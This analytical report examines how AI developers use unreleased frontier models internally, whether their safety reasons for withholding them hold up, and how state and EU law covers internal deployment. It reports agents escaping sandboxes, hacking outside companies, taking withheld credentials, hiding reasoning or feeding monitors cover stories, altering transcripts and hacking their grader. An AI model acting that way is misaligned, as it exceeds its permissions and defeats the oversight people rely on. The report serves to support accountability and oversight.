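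The same figures show how easily published results can mislead. OpenAI published something on roughly 9% of the problems, and a reader who saw only the manuscripts would not know about the other 91%. A proof also doesn't show how much computing it took, when staff first had the model, or whether a public model could have done the same with equal computing. Someone could test that last point by giving OpenAI's list of problems to the best public model, with no internet access and no training data from after October 6. The difference in problems solved would directly measure the internal lead in mathematics.

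These displays reveal even less about what developers use the models for. A company loses almost nothing commercially by publishing a theorem, but a better way to train models is a trade secret, so it will tend to publish the work that does least to increase its lead. A model that can make progress on 372 open problems in mathematics might also be very good at finding better training algorithms, and OpenAI's manuscripts don't show whether anyone has used it for that.

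### Is the speedup enough to make a lead compound?

METR compared Anthropic with its own past, which doesn't show whether a lead compounds. For that to happen, the company with the best model has to improve faster than rivals who don't have it, and those rivals use AI too.

A rough calculation shows how much delayed access to models could slow a rival. Anthropic's pace rose from about 15 AECI points a year to about 29. If 80% of that increase came from AI, AI was adding about 11 points a year. Suppose this contribution had grown steadily from nothing over the twelve months to October 2026. An otherwise identical rival that had to use models two months older, which is about Anthropic's average lead over the public, would get ten-twelfths of the benefit. It would fall behind by about 2 points a year, so a 5-point gap would grow to 7 in a year. If Anthropic's pace had risen to only 1.4 times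 its earlier level, the rival would lose less than 1 point a year, and if it had risen to 3 times that level, about 4.

On these numbers, exclusive use widens the lead, but slowly enough that a rival with more chips or one good idea could catch up. A rival that couldn't use AI for research at all would be much worse off, because it would lose the full 11 points a year. Fable's filter on frontier AI development makes it a little harder for rivals to use AI for research, but the companies most likely to catch Anthropic have strong internal models of their own.

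The leading companies may also be speeding up. In response to a similar record from OpenAI, Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) calculates that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. If every leading company is accelerating, the gap between their internal models and those available to the public may be growing, even if no company is gaining on the others. Kaplan explains that loss is only a partial measure because it doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that teaches models to write code and solve science problems.

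Anthropic's staff report much larger speedups than METR found, but there are good reasons to leave them out of the calculation. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 employees was that they produced about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI, though Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having every employee work at four times the speed. In a separate survey by METR (2026), the median reported change was 3 times for speed but only 1.4 to 2 times for the value of the work. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output. This assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and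 some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

By October, staff voting with emoji in informal Slack polls put the figure at about 12 times on average. This could be true while Anthropic's overall pace merely doubled. Amdahl's law, which Anthropic applies to its own work, says that if a share *p* of a job becomes *s* times as fast and the rest doesn't change, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

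times as fast. If 55% of the work of making a better model goes 12 times as fast, the whole goes about 2 times as fast. Even if AI made that 55% instantaneous, the total speedup would be only about 2.2. Beyond that point, a better internal model would help only by taking over some of the remaining 45%.

Computing power could be a large part of that remainder. An experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for chips, and a company with ten times as many ideas can't test them all. People are another limit, and Anthropic says human review of code has already become a bottleneck. But Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details, so it is hard to know how much weight to give this finding.

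The reliance on well-specified tasks is a more serious reason for doubt, because choosing what to research has no set answer to check against. Anthropic tested this kind of judgment by collecting 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asking Claude models what to do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged the suggestions. It preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. But on 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The models were getting better at correcting mistakes but were still far from matching researchers at their best.

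Anthropic replies that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, rather than from brilliant choices, and that Claude is already good at this. If so, the lead could compound even if no model ever acquires good research taste. Mowshowitz also quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027. In the rough calculation, if AI's contribution grew twice as fast, the rival would lose about 4 points a year from a two-month handicap instead of 2.

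## Testing whether the safety reason explains the gap

A company that keeps a model to itself usually says the model is dangerous, but it may also welcome the head start. Arguing about which motive is real rarely settles the question, because outsiders can't know a company's motives. However, they can sometimes check whether the company treats the model as dangerous when using it internally.

### Matching the limit to the danger

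One way to test the safety reason is to work out what the company would have to do internally if the danger it cites for limiting outsiders were real, and compare that with what it does. The answer depends heavily on the danger.

Misuse by strangers requires a capable model and a user with bad intentions. The risk of such misuse can justify looser rules for staff, provided that the company actually vets them and someone reviews the records. By the same logic, the company should give access to outsiders it can vet equally well. A hospital's security team is no more of a stranger than an engineer who joined last month, so the company needs another reason to turn the team away.

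The risk of model theft is a poor reason for refusing to sell access. Customers who use a model through an API never receive its weights, although they can train an imitation on its answers. The weights are on the company's own machines, and a thief could bribe or hack any employee who can reach them. A company that fears theft should therefore tighten internal security by giving fewer people access to the weights and requiring a second person's approval.

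The risk that a model will act against its developer's wishes hardly depends on who is using it. A model that hides its mistakes from outside users will probably hide them from a vetted engineer too. It can also do more damage inside the company, where it may have access to passwords, large numbers of chips and the code that trains its successor. Limits on permissions and monitoring should therefore be at least as strict for internal use as for outside use.

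| Danger cited | What it implies inside the company | What wouldn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by strangers | Looser rules for vetted staff, with records that someone reviews | Refusing outsiders who are equally easy to vet |
| Theft of the model | Tighter security, with fewer people near the weights | Wide staff access to the weights |
| A model that acts against its developer's wishes | Limits at least as strict as those for customers | More permissions and less monitoring than customers get |

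A company can pass this test too easily by citing only the danger that requires the fewest limits on its own use. Misuse by strangers, for example, requires almost no new limits on staff. An observer should therefore also consider what limits would follow from dangers the company describes elsewhere, in system cards or incident reports. If several dangers apply, the company should be held to the strictest requirement.

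### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview mainly because outsiders might misuse it. In the model's system card, Anthropic attributed the decision "largely" to the model's cybersecurity skills, which could help attackers as well as defenders. Other kinds of misuse mattered less. Anthropic thought catastrophic risk from new chemical or biological weapons would stay low even with general release, though it was quite uncertain about this. For known weapons, it had filters.

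If the cybersecurity reason was sincere, Anthropic should have admitted defenders it could vet, let them do security work, and released a similar model once it could stop attackers from misusing it. Its behaviour fits these predictions well. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026) reports that the preview went to about 150 organisations. Anthropic used automated monitors to look for three kinds of request: almost certainly malicious ones, such as writing computer worms; risky ones with some innocent uses, such as developing exploits; and everyday work, such as finding vulnerabilities. It didn't block partners' flagged requests, because blocking would have hindered defence.

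*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a news article on the launch, notes that Anthropic announced no plans for a commercial release. But in the April system card, Anthropic said that for a general release of a model with such skills, it planned to block clearly malicious requests and, in many or most cases, risky ones too. Anthropic had therefore described the missing safeguard in advance, and in June, once it had cybersecurity filters, it released a related model, Fable 5, with them.

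Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that Anthropic was selling a public version of the model less than three months after considering it so disruptive that no existing safeguards were sufficient. Either the filters improved quickly or the danger was smaller than it had sounded. The filter settings are some evidence for the first explanation. Anthropic admitted tuning the filters so cautiously that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, which annoys paying customers. A company that had merely wanted an excuse for the delay would have had little reason to keep inconveniencing customers after release.

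Anthropic passes this test so far. But the same system card describes another danger, which the company didn't give as its reason for withholding the model. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released, but thought it probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk. It compared the model to a skilled mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice by leading harder climbs.

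Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents during internal use and testing, nearly all involving earlier versions of the model. In one test, a simulated user asked the model to break out of a secured computer and contact a researcher. It did both, then, unasked, posted details of its exploit on obscure public websites. During ordinary work, it published an employee's internal technical material against that person's wishes. When asked to stop one evaluation, it also took down everyone else's similar evaluations. It also obtained passwords and other credentials that the company had withheld from it.

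These incidents were rare. Anthropic's monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 of the model's completions, and clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from its coding tool. But a company that uses a model all day generates very many completions, and a rate of one in 10,000 would mean 100 attempts per million completions.

This danger comes from the model itself, so the limits on staff should have been at least as strict as those on partners, but in some ways they were looser. Anthropic urged partners not to use the model where a reckless action could cause damage that is hard to reverse, yet its own staff gave the model extra permissions and less supervision. They had also widely used the earlier, more reckless versions. Anthropic concedes that it didn't know how much risk those versions posed when it first gave them to staff, and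 it calls the surprise "a concerning precedent".

In Anthropic's defence, the 24-hour review was a precaution it hadn't taken with any earlier model, and the company explained why the review missed the worst incidents. The worst behaviour occurred in very long working sessions, which the automated tests couldn't imitate convincingly. It was also so rare that finding it would have taken far more transcripts, and a small group of testers couldn't reproduce the variety of work that the whole staff would give the model. Anthropic plans to repeat the review for future models, with trial runs and more tests inside the tools that staff use.

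The risk of misuse by strangers thus explains why the public had to wait for a Mythos-class model, but not why Anthropic let its own staff use a reckless model so freely. There may be an innocent explanation, since the company learned how reckless the model was mostly by using it.

### Gemini 4 Argon

On September 30, 2026, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon. For the time being, it gave access only to vetted cybersecurity experts, to prevent hackers from misusing the model, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, wrote that releasing such capabilities safely "requires a phased approach". Google also volunteered to give the US government early access.

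Google planned to widen access in stages. *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that paid API customers and subscribers to Google's most expensive consumer plan would get access next, but that there was no date for a general launch. *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026) said Google would expand access once it was convinced the model was robust enough. Google was apparently convinced quickly, since on October 13 *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers.

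Google gave the same reason as Anthropic, and letting defenders in first is consistent with it. The delay also ended, as it should if Google was waiting for something definite. But patching was the bottleneck in Project Glasswing, so defenders of important software could probably fix only the most urgent problems in 13 days. If the delay reduced misuse, much of the benefit probably came from Google's work on the model's safeguards, and only Google could check whether those were "robust enough".

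For Argon, there is little information about internal use to compare with outside access. Google's announcement and the coverage of it included details on who outside the company could use the model and when, but not on how long employees had already had it or under what limits. Google cited only the risk from hackers, which doesn't require strict limits on vetted staff.

But Google also had evidence of the other danger. According to the timeline in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026), Google disclosed on September 18, twelve days before it announced Argon, that Gemini had unknowingly hacked three companies' systems in May. A company with that experience should be able to say what stops its next model from doing the same during internal use. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework tied its reviews of large internal deployments to a model's skill at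 machine learning research, so a model that was very good only at hacking might not have triggered one. The fair entry for Google's internal limits on Argon is "not stated", rather than a pass or a fail.

### Staff who doubt their own models

The public reason for both restrictions was the risk of misuse by outsiders. Mills's Axios report of November 2026 described a further worry among employees, who said that the strongest unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI had become difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

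The sources gave two technical reasons. More capable models are better at cheating to earn rewards in reinforcement learning, which can include getting around safety measures. Models are also showing less of their reasoning. Companies had relied on reading it to catch bad intentions, but the sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning entirely or gave monitors a cover story. One researcher expected models smarter than people to "be able to trick us successfully".

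Some employees thought that researchers could solve these problems, and others wanted companies to stop training new models. Other proposals would keep the strongest models inside the companies. One version would still let outsiders benefit through separate products for business, science and mathematics.

Keeping the models for internal use is the hardest of these options to defend if the danger is what the employees describe. It prevents misuse by outsiders, but the employees' main complaint is that the company can't control the models. The engineers who would keep using them say they can't tell when the models are deceiving them.

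An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. This concerns outside access, though OpenAI had also tightened its internal monitoring since the summer. Anthropic's spokesperson addressed internal use directly, saying that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe and that the company's responsibility "covers how we use models ourselves, not only what we release". The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. Anthropic has thus publicly accepted the principle behind the test, at least for the danger that comes from the model itself.

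The report has the usual weaknesses of anonymous sourcing. Axios doesn't say how many of the two dozen people had tested the models themselves, and "impossible to control" could describe anything from a model that ignores formatting instructions to one that breaks out of its test environment. Still, employees have little to gain from telling a reporter that their company's best product may never be fit for sale.

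### Too dangerous for the public, too dangerous for research

Patel and Brinton use the employees' worry to argue against the companies. They say that a model too dangerous for the public is also too dangerous for capabilities research.

Patel argues that when a company says a model isn't safe to release, it is often admitting that it can't count on the model to refuse harmful requests or on its monitors to catch bad behaviour. But the company relies on the same model's training, and on similar monitors, when it lets thousands of copies work on the next model. He compares this to deciding that a pit bull is too dangerous for the park and leaving it at home with the baby. Patel thinks that having the copies work on their successor is by far the most dangerous thing anyone could do with them. A rogue group of agents could corrupt the training data or leave hidden weaknesses in the systems meant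 to contain later models, and the successor could then do everything people feared from the current model, and more.

He adds that the problems a company has to solve before release are a subset of those it has to solve before letting a model build its successor. If that is right, companies that use a model for research while waiting to release it are doing the two in the wrong order.

Patel thinks companies should take the time to build filters and monitors before releasing a model, and he would even let the public version refuse frontier AI research. For example, he says Anthropic shouldn't use Mythos for capabilities research unless Fable is also available to the public. Brinton reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. The title of his post states the consistency argument, but he opens by complaining that the release delay is bad for transparency and intensifies the race between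 companies. Someone could accept those complaints while rejecting the argument about danger.

The subset claim is too strong. The problems that make a model unsafe to release overlap with those that make it unsafe to use internally, but neither set contains the other. A helpful-only model that does exactly what its users ask would be dangerous to release to the public, because some users would ask for weapons. It might be quite safe for research in a secure building, because it has no aims of its own and the researchers aren't asking for weapons. A different model could refuse every request about weapons and still quietly sabotage its successor.

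Patel's argument is strongest when a company withholds a model because it fears the model itself rather than the people who would use it. If a company's monitors can't recognise that a model is helping someone build a weapon because the user has disguised the request, that failure doesn't matter much in a research team with honest users. If the monitors fail because the model has disguised what it is doing, the failure matters more in research than almost anywhere else. So it is worth asking any company that withholds a model whether it fears the users or the model. Patel's argument has little force against the stated reason for restricting Mythos Preview or Argon, but a lot of force against what Mills's sources describe.

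### Does public release invite attack?

One reply to Patel is that release exposes a model to people who try to make it do harm, which most employees don't do. Outsiders may find a weakness that no employee would come across and post it on a public forum within a week of release.

There is good evidence for this. On September 10, 2026, Anthropic published a report on people who had repeatedly got round its safeguards. According to Millar's timeline, they attempted cyberattacks, misinformation campaigns, mass surveillance, and the development of conventional and biological weapons, and often succeeded. They were using models that Anthropic had considered safe enough to offer, with filters running. A model without adequate filters would probably be more dangerous in their hands than in those of a few hundred researchers.

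This reply shows that release has a danger of its own, but whether internal use is safer overall also depends on how bad each kind of failure would be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people a month try to misuse a released model, that 1 in 100 succeeds, and that each success does 1 unit of harm. The expected harm from release is then 10 units a month. Suppose also that each month of using the model to build its successor carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a hidden flaw that does 100,000 units of harm. The expected harm from internal use is then 100 units a month, ten times as much as from release. But if the hidden flaw would do only 1,000 units of harm, the expected harm from internal use falls to 1 unit a month, a tenth as much as from release.

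Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth. Patel's conclusion follows if building successors is as dangerous as he thinks, but it depends mostly on his estimate of the danger, and a company that disagrees with that estimate isn't being inconsistent.

Another reply is that staff must use a model to find out what is wrong with it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. This is a good argument for some internal use before release, and Patel can accept it, since he objects to using the model to build successors, not to testing it. Testing a model doesn't require a company to use it for the next training run at the same time.

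### Are insiders fewer, vetted and observed?

Companies mainly respond that internal use is safer because few people have access, the company knows them, and it can see what they do. All three help prevent human misuse.

The first two help much less against a misbehaving model. A company may have only a few thousand employees, but each can start many agents, and the agents can run all night. Vetting the employees also doesn't establish whether the agents will behave well. That leaves observation, and during 2026 several companies learned how well theirs had been working.

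| Developer | What happened | What the company concluded or did |
|---|---|---|
| Google | In May, Gemini hacked three companies' systems | Disclosed it in September and said the hacking was unknowing |
| OpenAI | Agents escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face; they also breached a second company | Said it would strengthen training, supervision, infrastructure and incident response |
| Anthropic | Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, in four disclosed incidents | Judged the behaviour misaligned and reckless |
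| Meta | A model hacked another company during testing | Confirmed the incident |
| OpenAI, again | In September, it disclosed that agents had escaped a test environment | Paused training for the second time in three months |

The attack on Hugging Face is the most serious of these. Agents running unreleased OpenAI models left the test environment of an internal evaluation in order to cheat on it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, found that the agents had used an unauthorised shared message board to coordinate a hack lasting several days.

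The agents had been passing notes to each other for months before that, according to the Fortune article *"We can't trust them completely"* (Gioino, 2026). OpenAI said the usual safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" during the test, and its report showed that its monitoring had failed to flag what the agents were doing. The people involved were vetted employees of a leading AI company, and none of them noticed for months.

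Anthropic's incidents had a more ordinary cause. The company had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concluded that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. Gioino notes that Claude was running without the safety monitoring and filters that Anthropic uses on its public versions when it hacked the first three companies. Meta's case, which CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), brings the number of developers with such incidents to four in one year.

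If a model may act against its developer's wishes, the limits on its internal use should be at least as strict as those on outside use. In the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, the model under test had fewer limits internally. Testing a model with its safeguards off can be legitimate, but whatever replaces them has to be at least as good, and in these cases the replacements were not.

Mythos 5 shares its weights with Fable 5, so a model can be acceptable for public use with filters and still break out of a test that runs without them. Keeping the unfiltered model internal was not enough to make it safe, and selling a filtered version would not have been enough either. The safeguards around each copy matter more than whether some version of the model is public.

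### How much the incidents prove

The known incidents did little damage, and all of them happened in tests. At least OpenAI's and Anthropic's were hacking tests, in which the model's task was to break into something. An agent that edits spreadsheets for the finance team is much less likely to attack an outside server. The incidents are therefore better evidence of how companies run dangerous tests than of how often everyday internal use goes wrong.

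But these are only the incidents that somebody found. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September that the AI tools investigators used to review the agents' records were "super, super unreliable", according to Gioino. His colleague Sam Manning said that the agents in the Hugging Face case had tried to hide what they had done and alter the transcripts of their reasoning. If agents can tamper with the records, a month with no known incidents may still have had some. Chan also suspects that the safety tests companies publish before a release don't represent the conditions in which the models have been used. A customer who reads that a model behaved well with its safeguards on learns little about how it behaves inside the company, where they are off.

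Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the small damage is misleading. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei believes more capable agents with the same aims could have caused a catastrophe, and he worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over many of the internet's computers. That forecast is a guess, and he has an interest in a rival's failure looking alarming. But he also says that similar, less severe incidents happened at Anthropic, and that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it.

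The harm in these cases also fell on outsiders, as METR had warned in January 2025 that it could. Toh (2026) concludes in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, written for the Brennan Center for Justice, that regulators need safeguards to cover risky internal uses as well as public releases.

Mowshowitz's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) criticizes OpenAI's own review. It calls the company's planned improvements good but prosaic, and complains that OpenAI hardly examined its decision-making, safety culture or approach to alignment. This matters for the test because someone decided to run those agents with the safeguards off, and better infrastructure won't help much if the next person makes the same decision for the same reasons.

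Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic each reported slowing down reinforcement learning after the incidents to improve safety. Slower training doesn't keep criminals away from a finished model, and it shrinks a company's lead, so a company worried only about misuse by outsiders would have no reason to do it. The slowdowns are therefore fairly good evidence that both companies now take the danger within their own organizations seriously, and they are more convincing than written reports. Outsiders can't yet check how much the companies slowed down or for how long.

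## Getting evidence from outside the company

Outsiders who want to check a company's account of itself can use legally required reports, what the company chooses to publish, the work of outside evaluators, and disclosures by staff. Regulators now receive more of this evidence than they did a year ago, but the public still sees little of it.

### California and New York

California's September 2025 law on frontier AI, *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer must publish a report on a new model by the time it deploys the model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. A model that stays inside the company therefore doesn't require a report.

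Separate duties apply to internal use. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The framework must also cover how the company reviews its safeguards when it decides to use a model "extensively internally". The company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

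Only officials with a specific need to know may read these summaries, which are exempt from the state's public-records law. From January 2027 the Office must produce a yearly anonymised report on safety incidents, but it doesn't have to report on the summaries.

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, and the Office's form includes a question about whether internal use was involved. But few incidents qualify. Most of the definition requires death, injury or a catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The best-known failure of internal testing so far is the hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the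 state said this attack didn't meet the threshold for a report.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk is a bigger problem for anyone worried about exclusive control. It requires a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. An executive who used a private model to manipulate a legislature would probably cause no such damage. Even a devastating cyberattack might fall outside the definition if the executive supervised it closely. A company could therefore comply with the law without assessing what its own leaders might do with its models.

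The bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Developers only have to explain whether and how they manage the risks. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue, and only the state's attorney general can sue.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Most of the act's wording on internal use matches California's. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires developers to send the quarterly summaries to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and a developer can change the schedule only if the office agrees. The summaries are also exempt from public disclosure. Developers have 72 hours to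 report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and penalties for repeat violations can reach $3 million.

New York's office can write further reporting rules, which could define "extensively" or require a report whenever most of a company's staff get a new model. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

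### Does the EU's AI Act apply to internal models?

Lawyers disagree about whether the European Union's AI Act covers a model that only its developer uses. Pistillo (2026) calls this an open question in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) think the Act probably covers most such models, though nobody has tested the boundaries.

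Their argument starts with AI systems, meaning models combined with the software and tools that make them usable. The Act applies to a provider that puts a system into service, which it defines to include supplying the system "for own use". A company that gives its staff in Europe an internal coding agent seems to be putting a system into service.

The argument is harder to make for the model itself. The Act's scope clause mentions general-purpose models only when a provider places them on the market, and an internal model is never placed on the market in the ordinary sense. But Recital 97, part of the Act's preamble, treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Companies nearly always connect an internal model to tools and data, so most internal models would come within the Act this way. However, a recital helps to interpret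 a law but doesn't impose duties by itself.

A developer could cite two exceptions in response. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. Article 2(6) excludes anything developed and used solely for scientific research. A company that uses a model only to design its successor might argue that the model is a research tool.

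Kwon and Casper answer that Article 2(8) covers work done before any deployment, including internal deployment, so it stops applying once staff rely on the model. They read Article 2(6) as protecting things like models built for safety experiments, whereas they class speeding up commercial AI development as product research. This seems the better reading, but "scientific research" is vague enough that a company with good lawyers could contest that reading for years. Location is another difficulty, because a US company may use its best model mostly in California. Pistillo considers whether the rules would apply if people in the EU use the system's output.

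The Code of Practice, which explains how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the Act, is clearer, but it binds only the companies that sign it. Maheshwari and colleagues point out that the Code's definition of "use" includes use by the signatory itself. Signatories must protect against insiders, and against models that try to copy themselves out of the company. They must also tell the European AI Office how they have used a model, including any use to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

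That last duty could produce the evidence outsiders lack, but it is part of a detailed report that companies must provide only when they place a model on the market. For models that stay internal, Kwon and Casper expect the AI Office to receive mainly a high-level description of the company's safety processes. This is hard to reconcile with their reading of Recital 97, because if internal use counts as placing a model on the market, the detailed report should arguably be due then too. The AI Office could resolve much of this uncertainty by saying which reading it accepts.

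| Law | What it requires about internal use | Who receives it, and when | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A framework that the company must follow; summaries of risk assessments | Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on the developer's own schedule; incidents within 15 days | The framework, with redactions; from 2027, a yearly anonymised report on incidents |
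| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Almost the same | An office in the Department of Financial Services, every three months unless it agrees otherwise; incidents within 72 hours | The framework, with redactions; from 2028, a yearly anonymised report on incidents |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Disputed under the Act; under the Code, risk assessment throughout a model's life | European AI Office; the detailed report when a model goes on the market; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | Reports go to the AI Office, not the public |

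### Three gaps in the laws

Kwon and Casper, writing in January 2026, found three weaknesses in these laws and in a proposed federal one.

The state laws, like the EU's, have an **unclear scope**. Neither California nor New York defines "extensive" internal use, which could refer to the number of users, the hours of use, or how far the company relies on the results. A chief executive's use of a new model while working alone might never count as extensive, no matter how much they achieved with it.

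**Fixed checkpoints** for assessment suit products released in versions, but staff can keep changing an internal model. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools every day in February. By March it may be much more capable, even though no single change was big enough for the company to report. The company decides which changes are big enough, and the EU's Code gives companies similar discretion.

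Quarterly reports partly address the problem, but models now improve a lot in a quarter. Anthropic's gain about 7 AECI points, more than the company's average internal lead. Mythos Preview was publicly announced 42 days after widespread staff use began, so that whole period could have fallen between two reports.

Missing information is the hardest gap to close. When a company sells a model, customers complain about it, researchers test it and journalists write about it, whether or not the company cooperates. Outsiders get none of this evidence about an internal model. Regulators can sometimes demand documents, but they need to know which documents to ask for, and from whom. They will learn from New York's registration rule which companies it covers, but not which models those companies run.

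Even the reports that do arrive are hard to check. Kwon and Casper note that both state laws require summaries rather than the underlying test results, and neither provides for independent verification. They contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site and see monitoring data as it comes in.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, defends the law as a first step. Policymakers may entrench bad rules if they act too early and leave society exposed if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. It relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the results, and lets the government check their claims.

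California has gone much further in relying on what developers report than in having outsiders check it. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, describes two newer state laws. One creates a voluntary class of state-approved auditors, and the other creates a register of AI auditors from 2029. Neither requires developers to hire an auditor. In November, the Governor of California announced recommendations for mandatory outside oversight (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026), but they are not yet law.

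SB 53 makes lying riskier. A large developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. If it redacts a published document, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. An investigator could therefore compare the two versions later, much as METR did with the public and private versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report.

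### Federal measures

The US federal government has focused on model releases. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). That window depends on a release date, which a model has only if the company plans to release it, so the models that stay internal longest could get the least attention. In November, officials wouldn't publish details, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether officials also ask about internal use.

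The Commerce Department's June export-control order, which led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5, was much more forceful. It is unclear whether the order also restricted Anthropic's own staff. In principle it could have, because US export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign employee as an export. If staff kept their best model throughout, as Brinton assumes, the order protected against possible misuse by outsiders but widened the gap between internal and outside access.

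The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29, provides for more scrutiny inside the companies than any other federal measure. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

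The commitments are voluntary, and what auditors can check depends largely on those standards. Auditors could check several things that no statute covers if the standards include who can use an unreleased model and who can override a safety decision. But if the standards cover only cybersecurity and paperwork, the companies could pass every audit without disclosing how their executives use the best model.

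### What to ask a developer

Since the laws leave the content of reports mostly to the companies, two groups of researchers have proposed what should go into them.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) sorts the information developers should disclose into capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. It covers any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can use it too. A company would therefore have to keep reporting on such a model after releasing it.

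Maheshwari and colleagues, at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, designed a single risk report meant to satisfy the California, New York and EU rules. In it, the developer argues that its AI won't misbehave and that its insiders won't misuse it. Each argument covers means, motive and opportunity. A malicious employee's means depend on how much more the internal model can do than a public one. Evidence about motive comes from vetting and records of security violations, and evidence about opportunity from access limits and logs.

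They warn that arguments from a lack of means will eventually stop working as models improve. Controls on opportunity can fail in unexpected ways, so companies need to keep testing their own controls by attacking them. In the long run, they expect motive to matter most. That view is reasonable for AI systems, whose training the company controls. It is less reassuring when applied to people, because no vetting process can establish what a chief executive will want after a few years with a model nobody else has.

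The developer has to show that internal use adds little to the risk from AI that is already public, not that it carries no risk. The further the internal model is ahead of public models, the harder it is to argue that insiders can do little more than anyone else.

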